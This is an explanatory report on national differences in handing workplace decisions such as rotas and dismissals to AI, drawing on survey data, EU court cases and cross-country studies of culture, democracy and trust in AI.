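# National management cultures and willingness to hand organizational decisions to AI

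## What it means to hand a company decision to AI

Companies have used software to keep accounts and count working hours for decades. Many now also use it for tasks that supervisors once did themselves, such as drawing up shifts, scoring job applicants or picking out people to dismiss. This is algorithmic management, which the OECD's page *AI and work* defines as the use of technological tools, with or without AI, to do some or all of the tasks that human managers traditionally carried out. Delegation is a wider term for giving an AI system some of the authority over a decision that a person or body in the organization used to make. A board delegates when it lets a model choose where to open the next branch, and so does a supervisor who lets one fill the Saturday rota.

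Countries seem to differ in how far they have gone in handing company decisions to software. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) draws on a survey of over 6,000 firms in six countries, in which managers in Japan reported fewer algorithmic management tools than managers in the United States or Europe. This raises two questions: how much countries differ in what they let software decide inside companies, and whether those differences make it harder for governments to agree on limits on AI autonomy. Such limits are rules on what AI systems may decide or do without human approval, from dismissing a shop assistant to acting unsupervised as an advanced agent.

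### Four steps of decision authority

Decision authority is the power to settle a matter, and machine designers have long graded how much of it a machine has. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out five levels, each named after the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs every action. At the highest, the user is an observer who can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. Company decisions need only four levels: a system can inform, recommend, decide subject to a human veto, or decide alone.

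A retailer with shops in the United States, Germany and Japan might want one piece of software to set weekly shifts and flag people for dismissal in all three countries. If the software only informs, it forecasts how many customers will come on Saturday and lists who has arrived late this month, and the shop manager writes the rota and decides what to do about the latecomers. Most retailers keep their AI agents close to this role. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), 90% of retailers let agents look things up but not execute anything, though these agents can still give advice.

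When the software recommends, it drafts a full rota and suggests, say, three people to dismiss, with its reasons, but nothing happens until the manager acts. When its decisions are subject to veto, the rota goes out on Thursday at noon unless the manager changes it, and the dismissal letters follow after 48 hours unless someone in personnel stops them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) calls a person with this kind of veto a human on the loop, who stands outside a process that will produce a decision anyway and can only prevent, modify or override it. If the manager is off sick for a week, the shop has no rota under the first arrangement but gets the software's rota under the second. If the software decides alone, the manager learns about the shifts and the dismissals at the same time as the staff.

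A company can give AI more control over some decisions than others, and often has good reason to. Two colleagues can swap a badly assigned shift, but a mistaken dismissal takes away someone's livelihood.

Software can do all the work of writing a rota without having any authority over it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults with AI experience about 45 everyday and work tasks that an agent might do for them, and many answers separated doing the work from having authority over it. One respondent wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Of the written answers that the researchers could classify, 48% described the AI acting on its own, 66% described it assisting or collaborating, and 26% described both. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the respondents were thinking of agents that would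 work for them. A cashier is in a different position, because the shift software works for the manager and the cashier bears the result at each of the four steps.

### A signature nobody thinks about

On paper a long way separates recommending from deciding alone. A busy manager can close the distance without noticing.

Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the control over what actually happens, which goes to whoever holds the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI: a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. If the retailer's software goes through sixty employees and puts forward three, the manager who signs considers at most those three, and may be too busy to do even that. The software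 has settled the other fifty-seven cases.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers about hiring software between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence indicating that they were using the tools to make decisions. In one case study, the tool marks every applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green applicants, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as fully automated, although a human made each one, but says that a person decides on the green applicants. The employers volunteered, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes the exercise as neither an audit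 nor an investigation, so the findings don't show how common this is among British employers. Still, firms that volunteer to talk to a regulator are unlikely to be the most careless ones.

Fully automating a decision, so that it takes effect without a person considering the case, can have serious legal consequences. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless a contract requires it, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Judges have had to work out how much human involvement takes a decision outside that rule. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a woman who had been refused a loan wanted information about her score from the German credit agency SCHUFA, which answered that the lenders made the actual decisions. The CJEU, the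 EU's highest court, held that the score was itself the decision. It played a determining role, because banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. Treating the score as mere preparation would have let companies get round the rule. The case concerned a score that one company passed to another, and it is debatable how far its reasoning applies within a single firm.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of four drivers who lost work when Uber closed their accounts for fraud. Uber's software flagged the drivers, and two members of its risk team, who were instructed to look at other facts as well, then took the final step. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, explains that this did not help Uber with three of the drivers because the company could not show how its staff had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no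 sign that it had let those drivers give their side. The court accepted that a person had taken part in the fourth case, where Uber had interviewed the driver beforehand. The judges saw the reviews as only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database. In October 2023 a further ruling ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

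*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that it is almost impossible to show from outside that a human really made a decision. It adds that a company can meet the human-oversight duties in the EU's AI Act and still have made an automated decision under the GDPR. The difficulty of proof hurt the company in the Uber case, because the judges expected it to explain what its staff had done, but it could help a company elsewhere. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that under newer British rules, formally having a reviewer may be enough to avoid the safeguards. It suggests that making reviewers give reasons is probably the strongest protection against rubber-stamping. The ICO asks whether someone can really influence the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. For the retailer, that would mean a personnel officer who opens the file, hears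 the employee and sometimes says no.

### Who may decide inside a company

Whether the retailer can choose its step freely depends on where the shop is. Managerial prerogative, the employer's right to decide how work is run without workers' agreement, is broad in the United States, where most private employers may change a rota or end a job without asking permission.

Codetermination limits that right by giving workers a legal say in company decisions, through seats on the board or through a works council. A works council is a body elected by a workplace's employees that the employer must inform, consult or, on some matters, reach agreement with. Germany is the best-known case. A German shop with a works council normally cannot bring in shift software until the council agrees, but councils exist only where employees have elected them, and many small workplaces have none. In Japan, courts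 limit employers by striking down dismissals that lack objectively reasonable grounds.

Law is only part of the usual explanation. A national management culture is the habits and expectations that a country's firms share about how managers decide, including whom they consult, how much they put in writing, and how openly a subordinate may contradict the boss. A delegation norm is narrower. It is a country's shared expectation, in custom or law, about which decisions may be left to a machine. Both ideas describe averages, and two shops on the same street can be run quite differently. Both are also hard to separate from the law. If the retailer's German managers hesitate to use the dismissal flag, they may think a decent manager should hesitate, or they may expect trouble with the works council. After decades of expecting such trouble, they might not know which reason applies.

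### Attitude, practice and permission

Discussions of which countries "trust AI" tend to conflate three things: attitude (what people say they accept), practice (what firms do), and permission (what the law and agreements with workers allow). Any of these can differ from the others. The retailer's staff in Ohio might hate the idea of software that picks people for dismissal and get it anyway, because little prevents their employer from using it. The staff in Cologne might be happy with automatic rotas but not have them, because the works council is still bargaining over what data the program may keep. The manager in Osaka might have the software installed, with nobody objecting, and still write the rota by hand.

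In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for firms to take decisions without human involvement, as the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) explains. People in the regulator's focus groups raised concerns about such decisions, although those it surveyed were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British personnel and recruitment staff said they automated rejections entirely. Yet most of the employers who spoke to the regulator thought of their own tools as decision support. Britain would look permissive from the statute alone but wary from the focus groups. Asking employers would not have settled the matter either, because a manager who reports that software only advises may be wrong about which step the company is on.

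### Authority that moves without a decision

Handing decisions to AI has become a bigger issue because AI agents now complete long tasks alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can finish. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. People can check each result when a program does one small thing at a time, but an agent doing a week's work makes many choices along the way, and its supervisors get used to letting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarizes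 a study by the AI company Anthropic of millions of interactions, including those with its coding agent. Experienced users shifted from checking each action to approving automatically, and the top users let the agent run for more than forty minutes, though experienced users also interrupted more often when something looked unusual. Authority can therefore pass to software through habit, without a formal decision to transfer it.

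Dismissal is a poor candidate for such a drift. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success, has brought large gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Drawing up a rota is partly that kind of task, because a computer can check whether enough people are on the tills. Models remain weaker at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Deciding whether somebody deserves to lose a job looks much more like a problem of judgement than one a computer can check.

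Some organizations have nonetheless given agents considerable authority. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* covers a poll by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics of 1,754 senior business and government leaders. In the poll, 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions, and 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. EY has a commercial interest in the 6% figure, since consultancies sell help with such controls. The 41% figure seems at odds with the retailers who let agents only look things up, but the two polls asked different people different questions.

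The retailer could end up on either side of that divide without choosing to. Suppose that in January it lets an AI agent phone staff to find cover when someone calls in sick. By summer the agent also picks whom to phone first, the same few people are getting the extra Saturday hours, and the managers approve the list without reading it. Neither head office nor the works council in Cologne agreed to let software decide who works on Saturdays.

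## Surveys of the public and workers

Since 2023, pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries how they feel about AI, including its use in management. Most of the questions concern AI in general. The few about particular management decisions are more useful here, because someone can like AI and still not want it as a supervisor.

### Eight uses of software at work

The most detailed answers come from the EU. Interviewers for the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (Special Eurobarometer 554, 2024) questioned 26,415 people in the 27 member states between 25 April and 22 May 2024. In most countries they interviewed people at home at randomly chosen addresses, and in five countries they held some interviews by video. They asked how positively or negatively people saw the use of digital technologies, including AI, for eight workplace activities. The table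 gives the shares for the EU as a whole and for the countries with the highest and lowest shares.

| Use of the technology | Positive, EU | Negative, EU | Most positive | Least positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving workers' safety and security | 67% | 25% | Finland 85% | Romania 50% |
| Allocating tasks or managing shifts | 49% | 44% | Malta 73% | France 35% |
| Collecting and storing workers' personal data | 44% | 49% | Malta 67% | France 24% |
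| Gathering extra information on job applicants | 43% | 50% | Sweden 68% | France 27% |
| Selecting job applicants | 36% | 57% | Malta 52% | France 25% |
| Assessing workers' performance | 36% | 57% | Malta 64% | Germany 23% |
| Monitoring workers | 31% | 63% | Malta 63% | Germany 14% |
| Automatically firing workers | 16% | 78% | Poland 33% | Denmark 2% |

Europeans are less likely to approve of software that judges workers than of software that protects them. They are almost evenly split on using it to plan shifts, but 54% view automatic dismissal very negatively, and more than six in ten object to it in every member state. A third of Poles approve of automatic dismissal, compared with 2% of Danes. The EU average for shift planning is a little misleading because it weights countries by population. At least half of respondents approve in 21 of the 27 member states, but low approval in populous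 France pulls the average down.

General enthusiasm for robots and AI at work is a poor guide to people's willingness to let them make decisions. Danes are the most positive in Europe about the technology in the workplace (86%), followed by Finns (80%) and Swedes (79%). Yet these three countries are the least willing to accept automatic dismissal, at 2%, 4% and 3% respectively. Only 32% of Finns agree that robots and AI can make accurate decisions at work, the lowest share in the EU, compared with 73% of Slovaks and 70% of Poles. Many Finns seem to like the technology as a tool but distrust its decisions.

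For most of the listed uses, men are more positive than women, and people who left school early or struggle to pay their bills are less positive than others. These gaps do not appear for dismissal, which 16% of both men and women view positively. Views on dismissal vary far more by nationality than by class.

The wording of the questions limits what these figures show. The interviewers' definition of digital technologies included laptops, smartphones and project management tools, so a person who dislikes "monitoring workers" may have been picturing a camera over the till rather than AI. The questions on shifts, hiring and performance did not specify whether a manager could overrule the result. Only the question on dismissal contained the word "automatically", which implies that the software decides alone. Some of the 78% may object to any use of software in dismissals and others only to the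 lack of a human decision-maker, but the survey did not distinguish between them.

When interviewers asked about rules, 74% of respondents thought it important to prohibit fully automated decision-making, ranging from 85% in Austria and Luxembourg to 61% in Portugal, and 77% wanted workers and their representatives involved when firms design and adopt new technology. Managers were more likely than any other occupational group to call each proposed rule important, although they were also the most positive about robots and AI at work. Interviewers did not mention the rules' drawbacks or specify which automated decisions would be prohibited, so it is hard to know how much of this broad support would remain for a concrete proposal.

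Among workers who knew that their employer used digital technology to manage staff, 63% approved of its use for tasks and shifts, compared with 36% of those who did not know. Approval also tends to be higher in countries where such technology is more common. In Malta, 28% of people with a current or past job report that technology has assessed performance in their workplace, and 64% approve of the practice. The corresponding figures are 31% and 53% in Cyprus, 13% and 23% in Germany, and 13% and 25% in the Netherlands. People may get used to the technology, or employers may hold back where they expect opposition or where a works council can stop them. A survey taken at one moment can't show which came first.

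### Fear of an AI manager

For *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (2026), Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, including India, Nigeria, Japan, Brazil and the United States, about AI entering six occupations: doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist. They described a manager as someone responsible for controlling or administering an organization or a group of staff. A conference workshop accepted the paper in 2024, so the answers are older than the publication date suggests.

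Participants watched a one-minute video about AI and then rated how afraid they were of seeing it in each of six jobs, from 0 to 100. Average fear across the jobs was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. The ranking of the jobs by fear varied much less between countries. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17.

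Any 20 samples will differ a little by chance, so Dong and colleagues estimated how much variance chance alone would produce. They pooled everyone's answers and drew 20 artificial countries from the pool, each with 500 answers picked regardless of nationality. The variance between the artificial countries was 1.0 to 4.2, depending on the job, compared with 13.2 to 37.1 between the real countries. Nationality therefore matters, but the differences are not big. The square roots of the real countries' variances are about four to six, so a typical country is four to six points from the average on a 100-point scale.

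The researchers suspected that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the traits the job needs. Participants rated how much someone good at each job should have eight traits, such as fairness, warmth and competence, and how much AI could ever have them. The researchers then counted the traits on which AI met the job's requirement. Each additional match was associated with about one point less fear. The count explains only 0.4% of the variation in fear between individuals but 40% of the variation between country averages, because averaging removes most individual differences. A firm could therefore use the theory to guess how a country will react to AI managers, but not how a particular employee will. The country-level test was exploratory, and China, Japan and Turkey did not show the expected relation.

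Participants also guessed how afraid most people in their own country were. They relied heavily on their own feelings and then adjusted upwards, so in every country more than half of the guesses were too high, from 51% in China to 64% in Nigeria. In South Korea and Britain, offering half the sample a reward for accuracy did not improve the guesses. Delegation norms depend partly on what people believe others will accept, so a manager who holds back from delegating to AI because "people here wouldn't stand for it" may be overestimating the resistance.

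The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* cites an earlier study by three of the same researchers, which gave first indications that people react worse to an AI manager than to an AI co-worker or an AI tool, above all where the work calls for listening with empathy or treating someone with respect. The article also suggests that AI journalists cause so little alarm because readers are free to decide what to do with what they read, whereas a court's decision leaves little room for personal choice. If that is right, staff should mind software that proposes a training course much less than software that sets their pay, whatever they think of its competence.

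### Trust and optimism

Wider surveys show a divide in trust and use of AI between richer and poorer countries. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with just over 1,000 in most countries. Their University of Melbourne team ran the study with some funding from the consultancy KPMG. In emerging economies, 57% of people trust AI systems, 84% accept their use, and 72% of employees use AI regularly at work. In advanced economies the figures are 39%, 65% and 49%.

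Positive attitudes to AI in emerging economies are strongest in India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Norway, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia are unusually positive for advanced economies. The divide between emerging and advanced economies remains after the researchers allow for age and education. Nicole Gillespie, who co-led the research, thinks the divide probably exists because AI offers people in emerging economies relatively more, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

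Newer polls show the same regional pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on several large surveys from 2024 to 2026, including the Ipsos AI Monitor. People in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are less optimistic and more skeptical.

These surveys do not show whether people would accept AI managers. The Melbourne study covered AI systems in general and three applications, of which only human resources relates to management. Optimism about AI is even weaker evidence of consent, as the 2% figure for Denmark shows. Countries' views on regulation are more alike than their levels of trust would suggest. About 70% of people in the Melbourne study think AI needs regulating, including majorities in almost every country, and a clear majority in every country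 expects international laws.

### Willingness by role

Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over*, tried to measure whether people would give AI a role, which is different from trusting it. They analysed 30,994 respondents to an online survey that a Saudi cultural centre ran in 35 countries in July and August 2023, excluding people who had answered less than half of the questions. For each of four roles, respondents rated their agreement with one statement on a four-point scale with no midpoint.

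| Role | What people agreed they would do | Average of 35 countries | Lowest and highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Use an AI companion for support in daily tasks | 75.7% | 50.8% to 89.2% |
| Mental-health adviser | Use a service such as a chatbot to talk through a minor problem | 60.6% | 33.0% to 85.9% |
| Teacher | Let an AI teacher teach their child | 49.8% | 24.9% to 77.4% |
| Doctor | Let an AI doctor diagnose them | 45.3% | 25.6% to 71.3% |

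Willingness depends on the role, and the four averages keep their order when the researchers adjust for differences between countries. The wording may account for part of that order, because the two popular statements begin "I would use" and the two less popular ones begin "I would let". Someone who uses an AI companion for daily tasks keeps control of them, while someone who lets an AI doctor diagnose them hands over a judgement, so in terms of decision authority the survey compares software that assists with software that decides.

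The researchers then built a model that accounted for each person's sex, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction, optimism and trust in online information. Trust in online information had the strongest effect. The predicted chance of accepting an AI doctor is 30.4% for people well below average on this trust and 54.5% for people equally far above it. (The paper describes this question inconsistently, since the scale ends in complete trust but higher scores are said to mean less trust.) Women were less willing than men in all four roles, and the gap was widest for the doctor, at 34.8% against 49.3%.

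After these adjustments, the most and least willing countries still differ by almost 30 percentage points. The personal traits account for only about 28% of the variance between countries. Yankouskaya and colleagues attribute the rest to national context or culture, which surely explains some of it. However, the model does not include age, education or income, so differences between the samples in these characteristics could also contribute, as could different habits in answering questions.

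The data also date from the summer of 2023, and none of the four roles is managerial. A further analysis gives some reason to think the findings are still relevant to AI managers. Answers for the four roles correlate strongly enough to reflect one general willingness to delegate, so a person who would accept an AI doctor will tend to accept an AI teacher too, and might also accept an AI supervisor. But this general openness may not extend to supervisors, because a patient chooses an AI doctor for their own benefit, and a cashier doesn't choose shift-scheduling software that way.

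### How far to believe the country rankings

India and Saudi Arabia are among the countries most trusting of AI in the Melbourne study and among the most afraid of it in the study of six occupations. China shows the more expected combination of high trust and low fear. The two surveys asked different questions, and people can both trust and fear AI. Most respondents in the Melbourne study reported optimism and excitement together with worry. The pattern could also come from differences in how people answer surveys. In some countries people readily mark the top of a scale or agree with any statement, while in others they keep to the middle. Someone who gives high marks to everything will appear trusting in one survey and afraid in the other.

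Dong and colleagues published their data partly so that others could turn each person's ratings into ranks and check whether a habit of giving high ratings had affected the results. Ranks remove the effect of this habit because they compare a person's fear of AI judges with the same person's fear of AI journalists. The finding that people almost everywhere fear AI judges most is therefore more reliable than the finding that Indians are more afraid than Japanese people, which depends on comparing ratings from different people.

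In the European figures, Malta has the most positive answers on five of the eight uses and France the least positive on four, which could partly reflect how people there answer questions. Swedes are more positive than Poles about gathering information on job applicants (68% to 54%), while Poles are much more positive about monitoring (50% to 17%) and automatic dismissal (33% to 3%). Answering habits can't explain this contrast, because a Polish habit of answering positively would raise all three Polish figures. The two publics seem to differ on which uses they find acceptable.

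Sampling is a bigger problem outside Europe. The Melbourne team, Dong's team and the Saudi survey all recruited people online, which leaves out much of the population in countries where many adults have no regular internet connection. Half of the Melbourne sample had been to university. The Melbourne team found that younger, better-educated and better-paid people trust AI more, so a panel with too few farmers and street traders probably overstates trust in countries such as Nigeria and India. Adjusting for age and education corrects this only if people who are online think like offline people of the same age and education. Eurobarometer largely avoids the problem by sampling addresses at random, but only for the EU, and because it averages just under 1,000 interviews a country, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about three points either way.

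Most of the questions are also hypothetical. Few people have had an AI boss or appeared before an AI judge, and their answers could change if they did. The evidence on how they would change is mixed. In the Eurobarometer, people who know that such systems manage them are more favourable, but they are also more likely to be managers and graduates, who are more favourable anyway. The Melbourne survey found attitudes becoming less favourable over time. It had covered 17 of its countries once before, in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, the share of employees reporting that their organization used AI had risen from 34% to 71%, while willingness to rely on AI had fallen in most of the 17. In Brazil, the share of people worried about AI rose from half to 75%.

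People can therefore use AI more while trusting it less, and opinion polls are weak evidence about who holds authority in a workplace. Gillespie and colleagues found that two in three employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Presumably some of these employees are among the 54% of all respondents who are wary of trusting AI.

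## Studies of culture, democracy and trust as explanations

Researchers who want to explain why people in one country accept AI more readily than people in another usually compare country scores. They score each country on national culture, democracy or trust in institutions, then check whether those scores correlate with scores for attitudes to AI. The results depend heavily on how the researchers made the scores, and some scores rest on less evidence than their precision suggests.

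### Scoring a country

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, built the best-known culture scores from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. He averaged the answers for each country and grouped the differences between countries into dimensions, of which there are now six, each scored from 0 to 100. *The association between national culture and AI readiness* (Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues, 2026) defines power distance as acceptance of an unequal distribution of power, uncertainty avoidance as discomfort with ambiguity and a preference for rules, and individualism as a preference for personal autonomy over group cohesion. The others are long-term orientation, masculinity (an emphasis on competition) and indulgence. Power distance has the clearest link to delegation, because Hofstede based it on questions about how often staff were afraid to disagree with managers, and what kind of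 boss they had and wanted. Employees who never contradict their boss may also be unwilling to contradict software the boss has put in place.

The management scholar Brendan McSweeney attacked this method in 2002. Hofstede had matched employees by occupation, reasoning that people who did the same job for the same company differed only in nationality. McSweeney replied that IBM had no single company culture that a researcher could control for, and that its staff, fewer than 200 of whom answered in some countries, could not represent a nation. He also thought the method assumed its own conclusion, since it treated any difference between averages as a sign of a national culture that everyone in the country shared. Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues report in *Individualism–collectivism* that concern about Hofstede's individualism scores is growing, but that no replacement is widely accepted.

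Cultural tightness is how strong a society's norms are and how little it tolerates breaking them. For *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her team measured it between 2000 and 2003 by asking 6,823 people in 33 nations how much they agreed with six statements about their own country, such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms". To correct for some people's habit of agreeing with everything, the team subtracted each person's average answer across the whole survey from every item. The scores run from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan. The United States has 5.1, the former West Germany 6.5, Japan 8.6 and Singapore 10.4. About half of the participants were students, and many national samples came from a single city.

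Gelfand theorizes that threats make norms strict, because people who face invasion, famine or crowding need to coordinate to survive. Nations with denser populations in 1500 have stricter norms today, with a correlation of 0.77 after she controlled for national wealth.

Critics doubt that the six statements measure cultural tightness. *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness* (2025) argues that the answers probably reflect stereotypes that people hold about their compatriots. Some of the items were unrelated to how people in the same country describe their own conduct. The paper proposes treating much of tightness as part of individualism, and points out that a society can be tight in one domain and loose in another. *A multi-country, multi-sector replication challenge* (Treviño, Egri and colleagues, 2021) had already disputed the measure's validity. A rival index by Uz instead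 counts a country as tight if its people give similar answers to questions about their own values and behaviour. *Cultural tightness and scientific capacity* treats this index as a measure of how homogeneous a country is, which is not quite the same as how strictly it enforces norms.

A society can be tight in one domain and loose in another, and this matters a good deal for attitudes to AI. Swedes are more positive than Poles about software that gathers information on job applicants, but far less positive about automatic dismissal. A single tightness score for each country would predict the same order on both questions, unless tightness made people more favourable to one use and less favourable to the other.

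Democracy scores rest on more systematic evidence. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) use three such scores in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) combines 60 indicators of elections, government, participation, political culture and civil liberties into a score from 0 to 10. Freedom House, an American organization, scores political rights and civil liberties from 0 to 100. The V-Dem Institute scores liberal democracy from 0 to 1, emphasizing individual liberties and legal limits on the executive.

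Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as governments, courts, regulators and companies. It differs from trust between strangers, which matters more for how firms distribute authority. Pollsters measure both institutional trust and trust in AI by asking people about them.

### Seven countries and 172 managers

Most of this research concerns the general public, but *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell, 2026) reports a vignette study of 172 managers in seven countries. The managers responded to written scenarios about strategic decisions in which an AI tool advises and the manager decides. The results therefore don't show whether the managers would have let the AI act alone.

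Managers in tighter cultures relied more on the AI, and government endorsement of AI strengthened their reliance further. Cerar and colleagues argue that people in tight cultures internalize norms and rules from the top of a hierarchy, so official approval of a technology influences them. This explanation is reasonable and fits the wider finding by Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) that social norms can reduce people's aversion to algorithms.

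But tightness theory could also have explained the opposite result. Gelfand found that people are more cautious in nations where everyday situations are stricter, and that tight nations have less access to new communication technologies and use them less. If the managers in tight cultures had relied less on the AI, a researcher could have attributed it to fear of making a mistake. The theory's prediction depends on the local norm about AI. Tightness should lead managers to use the latest tools where everyone expects them to, but make delegation rarer where everyone expects a manager to decide personally who loses a job.

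The numbers also need care. Tightness belongs to a country, so a study of seven countries has seven values of it, however many managers take part. Each country contributes about 25 managers (172 divided by 7), and averages of 25 people are noisy. Suppose that nationality accounts for 5% of the variation in how much managers rely on AI. The reliability of a country's average is then

*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

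where *k* is the number of people per country and *ρ* is the share of variation that lies between countries. With *k* = 25 and *ρ* = 0.05 this comes to 1.25 / 2.2, or 0.57. Only a little over half of the variation between the seven averages would then reflect real differences between the countries, and the rest would be chance. With 200 managers a country the figure would be 0.91.

With only seven countries, one country can also create a pattern by itself. The following figures are invented, and reliance is measured on a scale from 1 to 7.

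| Country | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightness | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Average reliance on AI | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

In an invented example, the correlation between cultural tightness and reliance on AI is zero among countries A to F. Adding country G, which is about as tight as Pakistan, raises it to 0.75, roughly the level needed for statistical significance with seven countries. Country G's high average reliance might come from its tightness, or from its 25 managers having been recruited through a technology firm. The real data may look nothing like this, but the tightness result is still a comparison of seven countries that differ in many other ways, because researchers can vary what a scenario says about the government but not where a manager grew up. Copenhagen Business School's *Why do managers across countries differ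 in their reliance on AI?* presents the findings as useful to multinationals and governments, but a multinational that used them to decide how much authority to give its software in each country would be going well beyond the evidence.

A far larger experiment tested the idea behind the explanation, that people in tight cultures respond more strongly to information about norms. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 16,089 people in 42 countries. Some read one of three messages about how many people worry about climate change or act on it, and a control group read an excerpt from *Great Expectations*. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a climate post, and effort on a tedious task that funded tree planting.

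Across three messages and four outcomes, tightness strengthened a message's effect in one of twelve tests and weakened it in two. None of these three results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. One message told people the true share of their compatriots (or of people in their region) who see climate change as an emergency. It raised belief by about two points out of 100 in loose countries and had no detectable effect in tight ones.

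Yet in the control group, which had read only Dickens, people in tighter countries were more supportive of climate policies. A study that only correlated tightness with policy support might have attributed this link to conformity. The managers' greater reliance on AI could likewise be linked to tightness without conformity being the cause. However, the climate experiment concerned the general public and the views of their compatriots, and government endorsement may work differently.

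### Democracy and acceptance of AI

Kiss and Rosa-García compared the 47 national averages from the Melbourne survey of trust in AI with democracy scores. They looked at three outcomes. Acceptance is how much people approve of the use of AI. Perceived trustworthiness averages nine items about whether AI systems are, for example, accurate and safe. Trust averages seven items, including willingness to rely on an AI system's output and to share personal information with it.

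On all three, people in more democratic countries are more sceptical. The table shows how much a country's average changes for each extra point on the EIU's ten-point democracy index. The controls in the right-hand column are the share of women, average age, four measures of education, income per head and three measures of AI literacy.

| Outcome | Democracy score alone | With all controls |
|---|---|---|
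| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.046 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | −0.173 | −0.068 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.044 (not statistically significant) |

As the only predictor, democracy accounts for about half of the variation in acceptance between countries. Adding the controls shrinks its estimated effect by roughly two thirds, leaving a small effect. With all the controls, two countries five points apart on the index, about the distance from a hybrid regime to a full democracy, differ in acceptance by an estimated 0.2 to 0.3 points on scales that run up to seven.

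The result holds when Kiss and Rosa-García use Freedom House or V-Dem scores, when they drop China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they use democracy scores from 2017, before the current wave of AI. Democracy remains linked to acceptance and perceived trustworthiness when they add an individualism score. It also helps to explain why acceptance of AI is higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones. Taking democracy into account reduces the gap from 0.51 points to 0.34.

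Kiss and Rosa-García acknowledge that 47 countries are too few to support many controls. Their full model has eleven predictors, or about four countries for each. Controlling for AI literacy is also debatable. People who like AI presumably learn more about it, so AI literacy may partly result from acceptance, and controlling for it could hide some of democracy's effect. But leaving it out could overstate that effect if people in less democratic countries get more AI training for unrelated reasons.

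Kiss and Rosa-García suggest three mechanisms. People who have long lived with unexplained official decisions may stop expecting explanations, and so object less to an opaque algorithm. People may learn to defer to authority in general. They may also defend whatever institutions they live under and extend that tolerance to AI. National averages can't show whether these mechanisms are at work or whether people in authoritarian countries hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes when a stranger asks them about it.

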